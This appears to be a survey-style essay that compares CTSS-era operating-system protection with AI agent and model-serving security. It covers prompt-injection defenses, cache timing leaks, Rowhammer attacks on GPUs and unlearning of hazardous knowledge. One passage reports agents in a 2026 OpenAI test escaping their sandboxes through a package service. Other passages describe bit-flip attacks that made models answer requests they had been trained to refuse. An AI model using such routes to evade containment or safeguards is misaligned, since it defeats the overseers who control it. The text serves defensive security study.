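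Most of these results come from older models. Kolluri and colleagues found that reasoning models handled variables and labels better than GPT-4o, so current models would probably lose less performance. Better models do not help when a task's next step depends on untrusted text, because the agent must still open the variable, use a restricted answer or ask somebody.

### Four difficulties with borrowing from operating systems

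CaMeL and FIDES apply established security principles to agents, and Christodorescu and colleagues identify four places where such principles fit poorly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, responds to each.

A trusted computing base is supposed to behave predictably, but a language model may give different outputs for the same input. Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build a provable defense on such a component. They suggest correcting the model with outside facts, as SkillFence does when it uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to catch a voice assistant's misunderstandings. The later paper excludes the model from the trusted base, a stricter rule than that of CaMeL and FIDES, which trust the planning model as long as it reads no untrusted text. A system that excludes the model can still depend on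 one, because developers often have a model write the security policy.

That policy is hard to write because an agent gets a new purpose with each request. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done", which requires only access to that issue and permission to write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. The runtime could clear the context and derive a new policy from the new request, but the agent would lose what it had learned. If the runtime keeps the context, it has to revise the policy while the context contains text from strangers.

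The later paper calls for software that translates natural-language requests into formal policies and then verifies the translation. A correct policy would match the request on every action in every situation the agent could reach. No procedure can check this directly, because requests are ambiguous and use words like "sensitive" that formal languages cannot define. The paper therefore proposes a weaker guarantee, a known limit on how far the policy can depart from the request, and leaves how to achieve it as an open problem.

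Christodorescu and colleagues also find that agents lack a natural place for the check. An agent that controls a web browser produces clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks does little to control what happens to the user's account. ceLLMate, a sandbox for such agents, instead checks the requests that the browser sends to websites, where posting a comment looks different from deleting a project. CaMeL creates a place for the check by having the agent write a program. This works only if each tool has a clear meaning, which a general shell command lacks.

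Agents sometimes need to follow new instructions that they find while working. The later paper suggests that signed documentation from a known maintainer could justify a less restrictive label. A signature shows who wrote the documentation but not that its contents are safe, so the paper calls for an explicit policy to authorize each exception and for the runtime to keep checking the agent's actions.

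### Two objections to checks outside the model

One objection to this whole approach is that a sufficiently robust model would make it unnecessary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that better models prevent many attacks, but argues that a model's decisions vary and that users' words are ambiguous. An explicit policy makes the same decision every time. The argument from ambiguity is weaker because, as the paper acknowledges, whoever writes the policy has to interpret the same words.

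The 2026 breakout at OpenAI has strengthened the opposite objection, that no outside check will hold against a very capable model. But as the paper describes it, the breakout amounts to a case of the confused deputy. The agents had no direct internet access, but they got a shared service that fetched software packages to make arbitrary internet requests for them. They also used it to exchange messages between sandboxes meant to be separate. No outside attacker was directing them, and OpenAI had disabled some of the models' usual safeguards for the tests.

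The containment was incomplete because the network restriction covered the agents' own connections but not those the package service made for them. Hardy's compiler had the same defect on a smaller scale. An agent can use some of the authority of any service it can reach, so designers have to check what the service will do on request as well as whether the agent may contact it.

### Why CTSS could ignore purpose

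The CTSS supervisor could ignore what a command was for because a person at a terminal had already settled its purpose by choosing the program and typing its name. If she deleted the wrong file, that was her mistake. The supervisor had to protect other people, not her, and her identity and the file's name were usually enough for that.

An agent's user supplies only the goal, and the model chooses the tool calls. Sending the salary file to an outside address is correct if the user asked the agent to send it to her accountant, but harmful if the agent is following instructions in a stranger's email. Both cases involve the same tool, file and account.

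Labels distinguish these two cases by recording where the instruction came from. Zhou and Zhang similarly distinguish information that may influence a decision from a source that may authorize one. For example, an agent can look up the accountant's address in a trusted company directory, but the directory cannot authorize the agent to send the accountant another document.

A request's origin is only a proxy for what the user wants, and sometimes a poor one. Suppose the user asks the agent to send the March accounts to her accountant, and the model picks the salary file by mistake. She made the request herself and no stranger's text is involved, so the call passes the trusted-action test and the file goes out. Requiring both tests would stop it, since the accountant is not among the file's readers. But requiring both would also block the call when she did want the accountant to have the salary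 file, unless she first added the accountant to its readers.

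## Shared hardware and model weights

Labels and permission checks control requests, but users of one machine can also affect each other without making a request that a supervisor could refuse. Users of a language model share the accelerator's memory and the model's weights, which are the billions of learned numbers that determine its output.

Memory protection only checks addresses, but it is still useful here. A model's weights don't change while it runs, so an operating system can make them read-only on disk and in memory. Programs that an agent starts then cannot rewrite the model, just as CTSS programs could not rewrite the supervisor. Separate processes also have separate memory, so one customer's program cannot simply read another's prompts.

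### Leaks without a forbidden access

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. A tax program, for example, has to read the customer's income to do its job, and it might then pass the figures to its owner. Lampson called the task of preventing this the confinement problem. He sorted the possible leaks into three groups:

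- Storage channels: the program writes the data where its owner can read it, such as in a temporary file.
- Legitimate channels: the program hides the data in something the owner is supposed to receive, such as the bill.
- Covert channels: the program uses something never meant to carry information, such as its effect on the speed of the machine.

Response time on a shared computer is a simple covert channel. To send a 1, a program computes heavily for ten seconds, and to send a 0 it stays idle. A second program repeatedly times a short task of its own, which runs more slowly during a 1. Neither program accesses the other's memory. At this rate, sending one 36-bit CTSS word takes six minutes. Other users' work adds noise, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can transmit the message reliably as long as the effect on speed is not zero.

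The supervisor could hide the signal by slowing programs down or adding pointless disk accesses. Lampson thought this might be inefficient and suggested limiting the channel's capacity as a more efficient alternative. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that closing covert channels would reduce performance by an unreasonable amount. Each program would have to see a virtual time that depended only on its own activity. CTSS could simulate a timer for each user, but users could still tell the time from outside the system, for example with a wristwatch.

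### Timing a shared prompt cache

Customers of a model service can unintentionally reveal something about their prompts to each other through reply times. Many prompts begin with the same text, so a service can keep the attention state for one prompt and reuse it for the next prompt with the same beginning, which makes the second reply start sooner. If all customers share this cache, a fast reply can reveal that somebody else recently sent a prompt with that beginning.

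An attacker can therefore guess a prompt in pieces. Suppose a secret has four words, with 50 candidates for each. Guessing all four at once could take 50^4, or 6.25 million, attempts, but confirming one word at a time takes at most 200. Real attacks are harder because caches often match longer stretches of text and network delays obscure the timing. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) finds that the signal's strength depends on the length of the shared beginning, model size, load and hardware.

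In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 services in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then a prompt with the same first 95 percent from another, and compared the response times with those for new prompts. The random letters made an accidental match with a real customer's prompt practically impossible.

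The audit detected caching at eight services, seven of which, including OpenAI, shared a cache among all customers. At OpenAI, the audit detected the shared cache in a model that turns text into vectors for uses such as search, but not in the chat model it tested. At least five services made changes after the researchers reported the problem. The audit did not reconstruct any customer's prompt.

A year later, *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) found no sharing between accounts that contacted OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks directly. The leak returned when requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards its customers' requests under its own account. The providers separated accounts correctly, but they saw all of OpenRouter's customers as one account.

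At Groq, the cached text was available to the second customer in every test. At Fireworks, replies to matching prompts started after 0.39 seconds on average, compared with 0.43 seconds for new prompts. OpenAI's leak was much smaller, with matches in 4.8 percent of requests. The sharing stopped when customers connected their own provider accounts to the gateway.

The evidence for Groq and OpenAI came from a count of cached tokens in their replies, not from timing. OpenAI charges 90 percent less for these tokens, so the count also affects the bill, which Lampson listed as a possible leak in 1973.

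Giving each customer a separate cache closes this leak, but providers can then no longer reuse cached work for text that different customers have in common. Customers on the same accelerator can still slow each other down, so Lampson's simpler channel remains.

### Memory that nobody cleared

*LeftoverLocals* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a more direct leak in some accelerators from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. These chips did not clear a small, fast region of memory between programs, so one program could read what another had left there. On one AMD card, about 5.5 MB leaked each time the accelerator ran a piece of work. One query to a 7-billion-parameter model leaked about 181 MB in total, enough to reconstruct the answer with high precision.

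CTSS's protection registers kept each program from accessing data another had left in memory, but the affected accelerators did not effectively isolate such data. Hardware and system software can fix this kind of leak. AMD's bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks* describes an operating mode the company created that prevents processes from running in parallel on the accelerator and clears its registers between processes.

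### Bits that change by themselves

Memory protection depends on a word keeping its value until a program writes to it. An attack called Rowhammer can change the value without such a write. Ordinary computer memory stores bits as electric charges in rows of cells. If a program accesses some rows rapidly enough, charge leaks from cells in a neighboring row, and a 0 may become a 1 or the reverse. The program accesses only rows it is allowed to use, so the hardware detects no forbidden access.

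*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of a separate graphics card. The researchers flipped eight bits across four memory banks of an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with error correction turned off. In their attack on a model, the attacker and the victim take turns on the same card. The attacker releases a piece of memory that contains a vulnerable bit, and the memory manager gives it to the victim, who loads model weights into it. The attacker then flips the bit.

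The damage depends on which bit flips. The models stored each weight as a 16-bit number with a sign, an exponent and a fraction. Changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 usually multiplies the weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. One such flip in each of five image classifiers reduced their average accuracy from 71 percent to 0.08 percent. This was the worst result from 50 attempts on each model, but eight attempts were usually enough for nearly the same damage. Flips in the fraction had almost no effect.

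Language models are also vulnerable to bit flips. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) cites a simulated attack in which one flip collapsed a language model's accuracy. It also cites PrisonBreak, which used Rowhammer on an accelerator to make models answer requests they had been trained to refuse. Making the weights read-only does not protect them, because the attacker changes them without writing to them.

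Error correction is a partial defense. The A6000 can store one extra byte of check information for every 16 bytes of data, which lets it repair any single flipped bit and detect any two. Three or more flips may cause it to change the data to another wrong value without reporting an error. Lin and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3 to 10 percent on machine-learning tasks with error correction on, and considered that acceptable for stopping their attack.

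A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) described a stronger attack, using access patterns that produced about 7,000 times as many bit flips per gigabyte on the A6000 as the earlier attack. In tests of four NVIDIA workstation cards with error correction off, two bits flipped together in 387 places, and three bits flipped together in 2 places.

The A6000 was the only card on which they tested the attack with error correction enabled. The attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each error made the card unusable until it was reset. They also used multi-bit errors to take control of the host computer by corrupting the accelerator's page tables, which determine which memory each program can reach. CTSS kept the equivalent information in processor registers, but page tables are stored in memory and can suffer the same faults as the data they protect.

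The researchers found no bit flips on the cards they tested with HBM, the memory common in data-center accelerators, or on newer cards with the A6000's type of memory. This is encouraging, but those cards may still be vulnerable, since better access patterns had already changed the results for the A6000.

According to a summary by OSG (2026), which advises operators of shared research computers, NVIDIA recommends combining error correction with an IOMMU. An IOMMU restricts which parts of the host's memory a device can reach, and CTSS's data channels had no such restriction. The IOMMU narrows the attack but may not stop it, because one of the GPUThor exploits worked with an IOMMU enabled.

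A driver update cannot fully fix the problem. Lin and colleagues recommend stronger error correction and memory that counts accesses to each row so it can refresh neighboring rows before they lose their charge. Until such hardware is available, a provider can prevent customers from flipping one another's bits by giving each customer a separate card or, on some models, separate memory channels.

### A fault in the table of blocks

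A fault can also let one user's request read another user's data without changing that data. The serving engine vLLM stores attention state in numbered blocks and keeps a table of the blocks that each request uses. This table does in software what CTSS's relocation register did in hardware. If a single flipped bit changes an entry from block 3 to block 7, the model reads block 7 as part of the request, even if that block belongs to another customer.

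In *BlockJack*, Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026) used Rowhammer to cause such faults on a computer that ran a small Llama model on its CPU. They made 20 runs of up to 90 minutes each. In 3 of 10 runs, the attacker's reply contained information from the victim's prompt, and in 8 of the other 10, the attacker's text altered the victim's reply. To make the attack easier, the researchers used a kernel module to put the table in vulnerable memory and paused the engine during the attack.

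In one example, a patient reported crushing chest pain and a numb left arm. After the fault, the model read another user's account of mild pain related to food and stress. It mentioned acid reflux and muscle strain before more serious conditions, and no longer told the patient to seek help immediately.

The developers of vLLM and of Sonar, a related engine, proposed patches that check whether a block is assigned to the request before using it. The processor's memory protection could not make this check because every block belonged to the same process.

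### Behavior without an address

An inference engine can keep each customer's attention state separate, but it cannot divide the model's weights among customers. To use the accelerator efficiently, it combines tokens from many requests into a batch and multiplies them all by the same weights. In CTSS, by contrast, each user running a compiler had a separate copy of it in core B during their turn. Sharing weights doesn't by itself leak anything, because running the model does not change them.

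Usually no part of a neural network serves only one behavior. Suppose a tiny network multiplies two inputs by the weights *a* and *b* and adds the results. Useful requests have the inputs (1, 1), and harmful ones have (1, −1). Training has produced *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, so the outputs are 3 + 1 = 4 and 3 − 1 = 2.

Suppose a model has two weights, *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, with a useful output of *a* + *b* and a harmful output of *a* − *b*. A developer wants to reduce the harmful output from 2 to 0 and keep the useful output at 4. Removing *b* makes both outputs 3, and removing *a* makes the useful output 1 and the harmful output −1. The only solution is to set both weights to 2. A boundary register cannot do this, because it can only allow or block access to an address, and the useful output needs the weights at both addresses.

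Large models have similar overlaps among billions of weights. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe hazardous and general knowledge as "deeply entangled" in the same parameters. They measured hazardous biology knowledge with a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25 percent. On Qwen3.5, the best of nine existing removal methods lowered the score from 83 to 44 percent by adjusting the shared weights. The score rose to 78 percent after further training on general instructions with life-science material removed. The method had apparently suppressed much of the knowledge without erasing it.

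### Giving knowledge a location

Overlap results from how developers normally train models, but they can train a model to keep some knowledge in chosen weights. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) did this with biology in a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Articles labeled as biology could update only a designated set of weights. For some of the other articles, the researchers turned those weights off so the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the designated weights to zero.

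The method slowed learning of general knowledge by 6 percent. The resulting model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn biology, the same as a model trained without articles on biology and several neighboring subjects. A model treated with an ordinary removal method needed 13 million. Some knowledge still leaked into the other weights. The leakage decreased as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but those models are too small to show whether the trend continues in commercial ones.

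*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a similar design with several modules, each trained on a different category of text. An operator can turn each module on or off when the model runs. This is the closest equivalent to giving a capability an address, since a runtime could choose the modules according to who is asking. But developers have to choose the categories and label the text before training.

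Jin and colleagues instead start with a finished mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. They add new experts and train them on hazardous text while training the original experts on general text. They then remove the new experts and adjust the remaining weights to suppress the hazardous knowledge that is left.

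On Qwen3.5, this lowered the hazardous biology score from 83 to 32 percent and a general knowledge score from 82 to 77 percent. Across the three models tested, biology and health made up only 15 percent of the general questions but 57 to 75 percent of the drop in the general score, so the boundary also removed some legitimate biology knowledge.

Results for another model, Intern-S2, show how much of the knowledge had really moved.

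| Intern-S2 after training the new experts | Hazardous biology score |
|---|---|
| All experts present | 79.4% |
| The same number of original experts removed at random | 78.9% |
| New experts removed | 64.3% |
| New experts removed and remaining weights adjusted | 29.6% |
| Remaining weights adjusted and new experts put back | 61.9% |

Removing the new experts had a much larger effect than removing random ones, so they contained some of the knowledge. But the original weights still held enough for a score of 64 percent, and adjusting them caused the largest drop.

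After the same general training that had raised the best older method's score to 78 percent on Qwen3.5, the new method scored only 43 percent. But this comparison is biased toward the new method, because Jin and colleagues did the training with the removable experts in place. Those experts could absorb hazardous knowledge before the researchers removed them. Someone who downloads the public version has to train it without those experts, and the 43 percent figure does not measure the effect of that training.

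When specific knowledge is confined to removable experts, a provider can protect it with ordinary access controls. The provider can keep those experts in a separate file and load them only for approved users, much as CTSS controlled access to files. Hardware can enforce this restriction, but it cannot be used to identify the knowledge that remains in the shared weights.

These experiments also separated subjects for which developers could collect labeled text, and following a command hidden in a web page is not such a subject. The model follows hidden commands with much the same ability it uses to follow its user's instructions, so a module containing that ability would be hard to remove without making the agent useless.
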